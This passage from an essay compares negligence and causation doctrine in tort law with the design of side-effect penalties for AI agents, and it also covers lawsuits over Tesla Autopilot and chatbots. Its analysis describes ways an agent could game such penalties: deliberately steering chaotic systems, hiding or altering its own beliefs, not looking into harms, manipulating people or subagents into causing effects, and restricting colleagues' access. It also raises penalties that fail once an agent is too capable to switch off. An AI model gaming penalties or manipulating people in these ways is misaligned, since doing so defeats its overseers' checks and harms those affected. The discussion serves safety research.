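The owners of ships damaged in the same fire brought their own claim, which reached the Privy Council in 1966 as *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*. Morts Dock had a reason not to argue that people knew the oil could burn, since its own men had kept welding above it, and under New South Wales law at the time a claimant's own carelessness could defeat the whole claim. The shipowners had no such reason and presented different evidence. On their evidence, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer ought to have known that furnace oil could ignite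 on water, though only in very exceptional circumstances.

The operators lost this time. In the reasoning reproduced in e-lawresources' *The Wagon Mound No.2 [1967] 1 AC 617 Privy Council*, Lord Reid said that so large a spill must have taken a considerable time and that a vigilant engineer would have noticed it early. He added that a reasonable person would not ignore even a rare danger "when it was so easy to prevent it," and would neglect so small a risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it.

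Lord Reid was qualifying *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an earlier English case in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. The tort scholar Richard Wright compared the two cases in an email discussion, *The refreshing SCC* (Wright, 2008). On his reading, a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is real and not far-fetched, even if very unlikely. Exposing people to a real risk is usually negligent only if the risk is also substantial, but *No. 2* added that a real but insubstantial risk can be enough if it is easy to avoid.

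On this reading, foreseeability excludes only far-fetched risks, and the outcome depends mostly on weighing the risk against the burden of avoiding it. A side-effect penalty based on expected losses already does this weighing. If an action has no benefit, like spilling oil, even a small chance of a large loss makes it a bad choice. *No. 2* therefore gives little support to a penalty that ignores every effect below some fixed probability.

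Foreseeability also has a moral justification. Owen, in *Figuring Foreseeability* (2009), argues that it is unfair to blame people for results they could not have anticipated when they chose how to act. But he concedes that the concept gives courts very little guidance, and cites two US cases about gasoline cans without childproof tops. A Maryland court held that it was unforeseeable as a matter of law that children would play with the can, because a label warned against storing it in living areas. A Wisconsin court thought it foreseeable that curious children might taste the gasoline or pour it out while playing "gas station."

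### The kind of harm and its extent

*No. 1* requires that a reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred, but not the amount. Under the thin-skull rule, a careless person who causes a foreseeable kind of injury pays for all of it, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In *Smith v Leech Brain*, an English case decided soon after *No. 1*, a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The lip was already precancerous, and the burn set off a cancer that killed him. Lord Parker held the employer liable for the death because a burn was foreseeable, and he did not believe the Privy Council had meant to abolish the thin-skull rule.

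The rule looks harsh on a defendant who could not have known about the victim's condition, but it makes sense as an incentive. Suppose that a careless bump causes a loss of 1 to 999 people in every 1,000 and a loss of 10,000 to the one with a thin skull. The average loss is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11

A legal system that makes defendants pay the actual loss each time will charge them about 11 per bump on average, compared with 1 if it capped the payment at the ordinary loss. The designer of a side-effect penalty can match the uncapped average by using the full expected loss, including rare, very large losses, instead of the typical loss.

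Deciding what counts as the same kind of harm is harder. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected his claim. If the judges had described both events as "burns from a known source of heat," both victims would have won.

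### Adequate causes

German lawyers had encountered the same difficulty in a theory that refers to probability explicitly. In the 1880s Johannes von Kries, a physiologist who also wrote about probability, proposed that an act is an "adequate" cause of a result only if it raises the general probability of that kind of result. In his best-known example, a coachman falls asleep and strays from the route, and lightning kills the passenger. The passenger would have survived on the right route, so the coachman's sleep is a but-for cause of the death. It isn't an adequate cause, because a coachman's falling asleep doesn't generally make lightning strikes more likely. It would have been an adequate cause if the passenger had died because the coach overturned, since a sleeping coachman makes that kind of accident more likely.

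In modern notation, an act A is an adequate cause of a kind of result E if

P(E given A and K) − P(E given no A and K)

is appreciably greater than zero. K stands for everything the observer who estimates the probabilities knows, including both the facts of the situation and the general laws of nature.

The answer depends heavily on how E and the act are described. The coachman's falling asleep raises the probability of "death on the journey" but not of "death by lightning." If the wrong road crosses an exposed hilltop and the description of the act includes that fact, his mistake may also raise the probability of a lightning strike.

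It depends just as much on K. An observer who knew the exact state of the storm could predict the strike, and the coachman's mistake would then raise the probability of death from almost zero to almost one. With enough knowledge, every but-for cause becomes adequate and the limit disappears. If K contains only what the coachman noticed, his ignorance excuses him even when it results from carelessness.

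Von Kries mainly considered what the actor knew or could have known. Later writers preferred a better-informed observer, and in 1951 Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a compromise that considers what an "optimal" observer could have recognized at the time of the act, plus anything else the actor happened to know. Critics object that such a well-informed observer can anticipate almost anything, so the test excludes very little. Including the actor's own knowledge is still useful because it covers someone who uses special information to cause a result that would look like an accident to everyone else.

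### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty has the same structure as the adequacy test. Its simplest form is

R = max over w of |P(V_w given X) − P(V_w given not X)|

Here X means that the AI is on, and "not X" means that something blocked the start signal. V_w is the list of values that the chosen coarse variables take in a possible world w. The variables correspond to the description of the result in von Kries's theory, and the AI's own beliefs determine the probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein, unlike von Kries, count any difference, harmful or not.

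Grouping worlds by coarse variables makes the comparison possible. A fully detailed world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero under one of the two conditions. But a group of worlds with the same air pressure in Dhaka and the same closing prices in Shanghai can include some where the AI is running and some where it isn't. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption may be acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

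In the case of the breakfast that swings an election, suppose the only variables are whether Alice wins and whether it rains that day, and that all four combinations have a probability of 0.25 without the AI. If the AI serves apricots without knowing how they will affect the voter, the probabilities stay the same and R = 0, even if the apricots turn out to decide the election. If the AI instead spreads false rumors that raise Alice's chance of winning to 0.9, the two combinations in which she wins rise to 0.45 each, and R = 0.2.

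The maximum becomes a poor measure as the number of variables grows. With 20 independent variables, each with two equally likely values, there are 1,048,576 combinations, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI rigs the election so that Alice is certain to win, every combination in which she wins doubles in probability and every other one falls to zero. Each probability changes by only about one in a million, so R is about 0.000001. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to detect an AI that takes control and forces the world into a narrow range of states, which would produce a large R. They said that "softer" versions of the formula might work. For example, half the sum of all the differences would be 0.5 for the rigged election, regardless of the number of other variables.

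They also considered measuring impact by the traces that an AI leaves. They reasoned that someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving record probably had very little impact. The penalty depends on how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps fifty years later, to work out whether the AI had been on. This resembles a time limit, because many traces fade. It also measures detectability instead of harm, so a murder that left no record would count as low impact despite the harm to the victim.

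### Chaos and deliberate steering

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a person who lifts a finger, which slightly changes the weather. That change delays a conception by a few seconds, so a genetically different child is born and the whole future changes. They conclude that an impact measure should count only effects that someone could predict.

Most penalties compare one actual future with one baseline future, so they include unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues took up Armstrong and Levinstein's idea and proposed comparing probability distributions instead. A designer would calculate the probability of each state given the agent's actions and again for the baseline, averaging both over disturbances that don't come from the agent. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that worked this way, although SafeLife did something similar by comparing averages over sampled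 states.

Suppose an agent drives a truck across town, and because of this it rains on a particular day next month. A penalty that compares one future with the trip to one future without it counts the rain as a side effect. But birds and other trucks also disturb the air, and when the designer averages over these disturbances, the chance of rain that day may be 0.3 with or without the trip, so the difference is zero. If the agent instead seeds clouds and raises the chance to 0.6, the difference is 0.3. The averaged measure therefore counts the deliberate rain but not the accidental rain, as designers would want.

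Without such averaging, an agent can exploit chaos to cause large effects at no extra penalty. *Low impact*, an entry in the AI alignment reference work Arbital, lists this among the problems with impact penalties and uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for it, "chaotic permissiveness." If every action moves all the air in the atmosphere and so incurs the maximum penalty, causing a hurricane on purpose incurs no larger penalty than switching on a lamp. The agent "might as well" send the air where it wants. It might even build a weather-control system so that its later actions would no longer disturb anything.

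Averaging can create a similar loophole if the designer averages over things that the agent knows. Suppose hurricanes hit a coast in 1% of seasons, and an agent has measured the air so precisely that it can tell which small movement will cause one this season. Averaged over all the states the air could have been in, that movement is followed by a hurricane 1% of the time, the same as in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. But given what the agent knows, the movement raises the probability from nearly zero to nearly one. The agent would therefore avoid a penalty for a hurricane that it could predict, because no one else could.

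Adapting the German court's formula, a designer could calculate the penalty twice, once from the standpoint of a well-informed observer and once using the agent's own knowledge, and apply the larger result. This would penalize the agent for harm from a hurricane that only it could foresee. The second calculation requires knowing what the agent believes, which is hard to find out if the agent gains by hiding it.

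Another objection, from Arbital, is that an agent penalized only for foreseeable effects might release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Suppose a leak will kill about ten people in a city of a million. Each resident's risk of dying rises by only 0.00001, which is below most thresholds, but the probability that somebody dies rises to almost 1. The objection is decisive against a penalty calculated separately for each person but has little force against one based on total deaths. As in von Kries's theory, the choice of description determines the result.

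All these measures become less reliable as an agent's model improves. The agent can then predict one definite future for each action, and because of chaos these futures differ in countless details. The difference in probabilities therefore approaches its maximum for almost every action, including serving apricots. Arbital warns that such a penalty could work during training, while the agent's model is crude, and fail later, when the agent is too capable for anyone to switch off. Limiting the agent's ability to predict would avoid this, but Lindner and colleagues reject that option because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

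Too little knowledge is also a problem. Negligence law holds people responsible for what they ought to have known, as it did with the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer. An agent that calculates the penalty from its own model faces no such standard, so it can lower its penalty by not looking into possible harms. Naiff and Goel point out that it may even have an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appear to have little impact. Developers can partly restore the legal standard by penalizing an agent in training for harms it failed to predict, but this only works for harms that show up during training.

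### The server example with probability thresholds

In the server example, a designer could count only events whose probability the deletion raises by at least a set amount. The table applies two such thresholds.

| Event | Rise in probability | No threshold | At least 0.01 | At least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the log files (day 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer cannot diagnose a fault (day 6) | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
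| Booking system fails (day 7) | 0.04 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Clerk releases a patient's record (day 8) | 0.004 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter misses a close election (day 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14.8 | 10.8 | 2.8 |

The lower threshold removes only the clerk's release of the record. The higher one also removes the booking failure, which accounts for more than half of the total. Both thresholds count low probability twice, as a discount for uncertainty does, because they remove events for being unlikely. Under Lord Reid's reasoning in *No. 2*, a precaution against the leaked record is worth taking if it costs less than 4, but under either threshold the agent gains nothing by taking it.

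Von Kries's requirement of an appreciable increase could mean either a difference or a ratio, and a threshold on the ratio of the two probabilities would give a different answer. The deletion makes the leak five times as likely, from 0.001 to 0.005, and does the same for the booking failure. A rule that counted any event whose probability at least doubled would leave the total at 14.8.

The total also depends on how the designer describes the harms. If the designer lists five types of booking failure separately, each with a rise of 0.008, none reaches the threshold of 0.01 and the total falls from 10.8 to 2.8. An agent can also stay below a threshold by spreading harm over many actions. If it deletes logs on 100 similar servers, each deletion adds 0.004 to the probability of a leak at the clinic concerned. The expected loss from all the leaks is 400, but a penalty that checks each server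 separately counts none of it.

The election adds nothing to the expected loss, even without a threshold, as in the breakfast case. That changes if the agent can work out from files on the server which candidate the delayed voter supports. Suppose it can then tell that the deletion will raise Bob's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.52, and the designers count a changed result as a loss of 1,000. The election then adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 to the expected loss, more than the rest of the chain combined, but a threshold of 0.05 would exclude it.

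## Limits set at other people's choices

A probability threshold treats a person's decision like any other event. In the server example, a clerk who skips the identity check counts the same as a faulty cable that exposes the same record. But under an older idea in tort law, someone who freely chooses to do wrong may be solely responsible for the consequences, even when the choice was easy to predict.

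### The burning bracken and the lighted squib

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts mostly rely on the causal ideas of ordinary speech, including the idea that a free, deliberate and informed human act ends a causal chain. In their example, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a normal breeze carries the flames to a forest, A caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying and B, who has no connection with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, B caused the forest fire and A did not. Under the but-for test, A is a cause in both cases, because there would have been no fire without the cigarette.

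Lawyers call both the breeze and the petrol intervening causes because they come between A's act and the harm. An intervening cause that ends the first actor's liability is called a superseding cause. Hart and Honoré treat only the petrol as superseding.

The principle applies only when the later person's choice is free, as the English case *Scott v Shepherd* (1773) shows. Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small gunpowder firework, into a covered market, where it landed on a gingerbread stall. A bystander called Willis threw it across the market to protect himself and the stall. It landed by another trader, Ryal, who threw it on to save his own goods, and it exploded in Scott's face and cost him an eye. Willis and Ryal could each have stamped on the squib, but the court still held Shepherd liable. Chief Justice De Grey did not regard them as free agents, because they acted under "a compulsive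 necessity for their own safety and self-preservation." Blackstone dissented. He thought that Shepherd's act had ended when the squib first came to rest, so Scott's injury was indirect and he had brought the wrong form of action.

Acts done under threat or in an emergency therefore do not break the causal chain, and neither do acts done in ignorance. Someone who relabels a poison as medicine is still responsible when a nurse unknowingly injects it. Hart and Honoré also recognized that people can be responsible for another's fully voluntary act if they induced it, for example with a bribe.

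A harder group of cases involves opportunities. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewelry. The theft was as free, deliberate and informed as an act can be, yet the English Court of Appeal made the decorator pay, because keeping thieves out was the reason he should have locked the door. Hart and Honoré accepted such results but classed them separately, as cases in which the wrong consists of giving someone else the chance to do harm. That keeps the principle consistent at a price. A court can no longer apply it by looking only at the later act, since it also needs to know why the earlier one was careless. (Whether principles like this one describe causation or express policy is a separate dispute.)

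### A rescue in Denver

Modern courts have mostly made the exception the general rule. If the intervening act was foreseeable, it does not release the first wrongdoer from liability, even if it was a crime. In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court applied this test to an incident involving two free choices, a rescuer's and an attacker's.

Near midnight on St. Patrick's Day in 2014, a drunk passenger named Curt Glinton argued with a cab driver, Ali Yusuf, over a $6.50 fare and began punching him from the back seat. Jose Garcia, who had been waiting for a cab, heard Yusuf call for help and told Glinton to stop. Glinton attacked Garcia, got into the driver's seat and ran him over, then reversed into him. Garcia sued the cab company for failing to install an interior camera and a partition between the seats. A jury awarded him $1,605,000 and attributed 45% of the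 fault to the company and 55% to Glinton.

Garcia's own choice was easy to deal with under the rescue doctrine. Courts assume that danger will attract rescuers, so a defendant cannot argue that the decision to help broke the chain of causation. Harm to the rescuer must still be foreseeable. For example, a defendant who carelessly starts a house fire generally won't be liable if lightning strikes someone who comes to put it out.

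An intermediate appeals court treated Glinton's actions over the seven minutes as three separate crimes: the assault in the cab, the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon. It thought the company could have anticipated the first but not the other two, which it treated as superseding causes. The Colorado Supreme Court unanimously restored the verdict. It found that jurors could reasonably see the actions as one continuous, quickly escalating response to a rescue, and that they had evidence the company knew of the danger. The company's safety manual described three types of passenger to watch for, one of them homicidal, and its general manager agreed that a commandeered taxi could injure pedestrians.

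The higher court found only that a reasonable jury could think Glinton's use of the cab was foreseeable, which is a lower bar than finding that it was. The result depended on whether the judges described one episode or three crimes, and the Colorado courts left that choice to jurors who had heard the evidence. Anyone who copies the rule into a program has to choose the description beforehand.

The foreseeability test also drops most of what was distinctive about Hart and Honoré's principle. Glinton acted deliberately, and drunken anger doesn't make an assault unfree. But a court that asks only whether such an assault was likely enough for a sensible company to consider treats the attacker as one more risk to estimate, like a worn brake. The older idea survives in the division of fault, since the jury could hold the company responsible and still assign the larger share to the man who drove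 the cab.

### Suits over AI systems

Courts have begun to face the same question about companies that make AI products, and the clearest result so far involves Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car went through an intersection and hit a couple standing by their parked vehicle. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

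Tesla blamed McGee and argued that no system of that type could have prevented the crash. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury found him 67% responsible. The law firm Hanson Bridgett explains that the jury found both a defect in Autopilot and McGee's negligence to be legal causes of the harm. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict. The case is a weak test of the free-act principle because McGee was careless and meant no harm, so Hart and Honoré would not have ended the causal chain at him either.

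Suicide is a more difficult case because the victim causes the death, and may do so deliberately. Megan Garcia (no relation to the Denver case) sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss her negligence claim and treated the suicide as a question of duty. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty, which can arise from taking custody of someone, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. The judge relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take care to reduce it.

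Proximate cause came up directly in the claim that the company had failed to warn parents. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge allowed the claim to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the app caused anything. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the parties had agreed to settle, so no jury will consider causation unless the case reopens.

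OpenAI has contested causation in similar suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, accuse its chatbot ChatGPT of coaching him to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's answer to the suit. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, and said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also blamed his misuse of the service, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts concerns factual cause, since it suggests that he might have died anyway. The argument from misuse is closer to the free-act principle, because it attributes his death to what he chose to do.

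Other suits involve a third party's crime. Courthouse News reports that the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, whose son killed her and then himself, argues that OpenAI is liable for the son's actions because ChatGPT fed his delusions. Even if a court applied Hart and Honoré's principle, it might not protect the company, since a man acting on delusions is hardly informed. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI's defense rests instead on foreseeability. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

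The rulings in the OpenAI cases have so far been mostly procedural. In February 2026 a judge coordinated at least nine California suits, including the Raine and Adams cases, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge declined to halt a related suit over the Adams killing. Neither judge decided whether a user's act breaks the chain of causation, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still waiting to learn whether the company is responsible.

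A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, took effect in January 2026 and bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the system did so autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Under this law, an AI system's "decision" therefore cannot be the free act that ends the chain of causation, but a human user's decision still might be.

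### How people divide causation among users, AI systems and developers

The argument that California ruled out seems natural to many people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts and the account holders lose money, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the loss. The stories varied in who set the goal and who chose the hacking.

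| Story | Human's average rating | AI's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 56 for the AI's order | 84 for the human's hacking |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 27 for the AI's request | 93 for the human's choice |

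In the last two rows the roles are swapped, so the AI's rating comes first.

When the user asked only for money, participants treated the AI's choice of an illegal method much as Hart and Honoré would treat a person's. When the user ordered the hacking, participants attributed more causation to the user than to the AI, although the AI acted last. In an earlier study with two humans, participants had instead attributed more causation to the person who carried out the act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less able to refuse, which would also explain why they gave a high causation rating to a human who hacked on an AI's orders.

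Adding a developer to the story changed the user's ratings more than the AI's. In one version the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI, despite the developer's distance from the loss. In another experiment the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that executed it. When the AI had chosen the method, this division cut the user's rating from 51 to 25, though the user had done the same thing. Beebee's problem of counting links thus has a psychological counterpart, since describing a chain in finer detail can make an early contributor seem less of a cause.

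These are ratings of one invented crime, not verdicts. They suggest that a designer who wants a limit to match common sense would need to know how independent the later actor was, and that the answer would change with how someone tells the story.

### The sushi restaurant

Designers of side-effect penalties have a practical reason to care who caused a change. An agent penalized for what other people do has an incentive to stop them from doing it. Krakovna and colleagues built their sushi environment to test for this behavior, which they call interference.

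The environment is a small grid with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. The belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. On the way, it can go around the dish or knock it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so they earn the same task reward.

A penalty based on the starting state gives an agent a reason to interfere with other people's choices. Suppose a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt, and the deviation is 0 if the agent can still return to the starting state and 1 if it can't. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the customer eats it and nobody can restore it, so the deviation is 1. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still put it back, so the deviation is 0. The agent therefore deprives the customer of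 a meal to keep the starting state reachable.

An inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. The penalty then excludes anything other people would have done anyway, including harmful acts. Similarly, the law usually doesn't hold a bystander liable for failing to prevent harm that someone else causes.

The comparison gets harder when people react to the agent. Suppose the agent moves a vase to a lower shelf, and a visitor who would otherwise have walked past picks it up and smashes it. The vase would have survived if the agent had never acted, so under an inaction baseline that runs from the start, the agent is penalized for the visitor's decision.

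### Policing people or acting through them

In 2018 the AI researcher Alexander Turner, who later helped develop attainable utility preservation, described the choice that this creates. Let a stand for what the agent does and 0 for doing nothing. Let hₐ be what a person does after seeing the agent act, and h₀ what the person does after seeing it stay idle. One way to list the agent's side effects is

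effects(hₐ, a) − effects(h₀, 0)

where the minus sign removes from the first list everything that is also in the second. This version holds the agent responsible for people's reactions. Another version keeps the person's reaction the same on both sides:

effects(hₐ, a) − effects(hₐ, 0)

Suppose the agent tells a man that a vase belongs to his rival, and the man smashes it. He would not have done so if the agent had stayed silent, so the first formula counts the broken vase. In the second formula, he smashes it on both sides of the comparison, as if he had heard the remark either way, so the breakage cancels out.

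Each version creates a bad incentive. Under the first, the agent has reason to restrict what people can do, since their reactions add to its penalty. Turner called this tendency "clinginess" and imagined an agent taking precautions everywhere its influence might reach. Under the second, an agent that wants the vase broken can get a person to break it without penalty. A stepwise baseline that ignores later reactions has the same loophole.

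A defender of the first formula can reply that confining people is itself a large side effect, so the agent might instead learn from the penalty to avoid influencing them. This is plausible for drastic measures but less so for measures that add little to the penalty. If the agent expects a colleague's reactions to add 50 to its penalty and quietly revoking the colleague's access to add 5, it revokes the access.

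People's choices also complicate the baseline. If an agent did nothing, its owners would probably think it was broken and replace it. The baseline would then include the replacement's side effects, so the agent could cause similar ones without increasing its penalty. Designers can stipulate that people would carry on as usual, but then the baseline is not what would really happen.

Turner's second formula also gives the wrong result when the agent creates an opportunity. Suppose a person can reach a vase only after the agent has moved it. If the agent does nothing, the person's blow misses, so the broken vase appears only in the first list and the formula penalizes the agent for it. Turner wanted to avoid penalizing the agent for the person's decision, and refined the comparison step by step to do so. But if the agent's job was to keep the vase out of reach of someone likely to smash it,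 moving it within reach is exactly the kind of act for which the decorator in *Stansbie v Troman* was held liable.

Turner doubted that a formula free of value judgments could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action happens to prompt someone to break it. Tort law draws that line using Hart and Honoré's three conditions, that the person's act be free, deliberate and informed. Coercion at gunpoint fails the first condition, and deception by the agent fails the third. A penalty that stopped only at acts meeting all three would close the crudest loopholes, but it would need a reliable way to recognize such acts, including in cases that divide people, such as flattery or an appeal to a grievance the agent knows about. If the agent's own model classifies the acts, the agent gains whenever the model overestimates how free people are. The same loophole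 exists if the agent builds or instructs a subagent, another program that acts on its behalf, and lets it cause the effects.

### Objectives that ignore some causal paths

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt change what an agent can gain from causing an effect instead of deciding who is to blame for it. Designers draw a causal diagram of how actions lead to reward and mark the parts that the agent should not use as a means, such as a user's opinions. They then train the agent only on the reward that its actions produce through other paths.

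In the simplest case the quantity to maximize is

expected value of R(a, O(a₀))

Here a is the action the agent considers, a₀ is a harmless default action, and O(a₀) is the opinions the user would have held if the agent had taken the default. The agent gets credit for what its action does directly but never for what it achieves by changing the user's opinions.

An agent that chooses what a news feed shows might earn one point per click. A balanced feed gets 10 clicks today and 10 tomorrow. An inflammatory feed gets 9 today, but it makes the reader angrier and gets 15 tomorrow. An ordinary agent compares 20 with 24 and picks the inflammatory feed. A path-specific agent calculates tomorrow's clicks as if the reader held the opinions the balanced feed would have produced. If that calmer reader would click on inflammatory articles 9 times, the inflammatory feed's total is 18, and the agent picks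 the balanced feed.

The method removes the agent's motive to cause an effect but doesn't penalize the effect itself. If a calm reader clicked 11 times a day on inflammatory articles, the agent would choose them only because 22 clicks is more than 20, and the reader would become angrier as a by-product. Path-specific objectives therefore suit parts of the world that are vulnerable to deliberate pressure but fairly resistant to accidental influence, a condition the researchers stress.

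The method could address Turner's two problems by holding people's choices at their default values in both the reward and the penalty. An agent that wanted a vase broken would gain nothing by provoking someone to break it, because the calculation would assume that the person left it alone. It would also gain nothing by restraining people, because their reactions would no longer affect its penalty. But the agent would get no credit for persuading a colleague to repair a fault, which may be the best way to do its job. It would also not be penalized for harm it accidentally causes through other people, the kind a negligence court would examine first.

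### What developers tell their models

Companies that train language models address these problems in written guidance as well as in rewards. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions, and uninstructed actions to a higher standard than requested ones. Under this guidance, Claude should also consider whether it would be a distant cause or a direct contributor, along with other factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is. Someone else's free choice therefore reduces the weight of a harm but does not eliminate it, which is closer to the Denver jury's percentages than to Hart and Honoré.

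The same document guards against clinginess. It gives Claude special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but places many limits on stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, models likewise should not adopt goals of their own, such as enforcing laws or morality. They also should not help users commit wrongs, so a user's free choice to misuse an answer doesn't excuse the model for giving it when the user's intention was plain.

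The Model Spec is more detailed about side effects. It tells an agent to minimize unintended changes, such as deleted data or money spent, to inform the people concerned of significant ones, ideally in advance, and to prefer methods that are easy to reverse. For a server agent, that would mean copying the logs before deleting them or asking the operator first.

Both companies also tell their models not to manipulate people, which addresses the loophole in Turner's second formula. Separate rules against manipulation and policing others are easier to write than one formula that prevents both. But a model has to interpret words such as "free" and "manipulate" in each new situation, and written guidance alone doesn't ensure that it follows its own interpretation.

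### The server example with a limit at the clerk

Under a simple version of the free-act principle, the agent's responsibility in the server example stops at the clerk. Under the test from the Denver case, it continues if the clerk's misconduct was foreseeable, and overworked staff can be expected to skip checks. The last column of the table applies the jury's division, which assigns the agent 45% of the loss that follows the clerk's act.

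| Event | Stop at the clerk | Clerk's misconduct foreseeable | 45% share after the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the log files (day 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer cannot diagnose a fault (day 6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Booking system fails (day 7) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Clerk releases a patient's record (day 8) | 0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Voter misses a close election (day 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 14.8 | 12.6 |

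The clerk's act fits the principle less well than the first column assumes. The clerk chose to skip the check, but not to give the record to a stranger. Hart and Honoré's B poured petrol to spread the fire, whereas the clerk is more like McGee reaching for his phone. Under a strict reading of the principle, the chain would therefore continue and the total would be 14.8, regardless of foreseeability. If the clerk had sold the record, the total would be 10.8.

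Penalizing the agent for what the clerk does also gives it a reason to control the clerk. If the agent can lock the clinic's records until the backlog clears, it gains by doing so whenever the lock prevents the leak and adds less than 4 to its penalty, even if the clinic would rather keep working and accept the risk. If the penalty stops at the clerk's choice, the agent has no reason to control the clerk, but it also has no reason to warn the clinic.

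The penalty changes much more when a person starts the chain. Suppose the agent only shows the operator a list of large files, and the operator deletes the logs. If the operator knows what the logs are for, a penalty that stops at free, deliberate and informed acts drops to 0. Designers may want this, because it rewards the agent for asking. But the penalty would also be 0 if the agent left out the fact that engineers need the logs, unless the penalty function could detect that the operator did not know.

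## The scope-of-risk rule in tort law

Under the scope-of-risk rule in negligence law, a careless person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator who left a door unlocked had to pay for stolen jewelry because keeping thieves out was the reason to lock the door. The same reasoning might have excused him if the wind had blown the unlocked door open and knocked over a lamp.

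A court must work out why the conduct was wrong before it can apply this rule. Measuring the causal chain or estimating how likely each link was is not enough.

### Sheep without pens

The usual starting point is an English case, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). An 1869 statute on contagious animal diseases required ships to carry animals in separate pens. A shipowner ignored it, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would arguably have kept them on the ship. The Court of Exchequer rejected the claim because Parliament had required the pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep animals from drowning.

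Hurd and Moore recount how lawyers drew on *Gorris* in cases where someone had broken a criminal statute, asking whether the legislature wanted to prevent this type of harm and whether it wanted to protect people like the plaintiff. In 1909 the law professor Joseph Bingham proposed asking similar questions in every negligence case. He argued that the law imposes each duty for a reason and that the reason should determine how far the duty extends. He thought courts could then stop asking about proximate cause.

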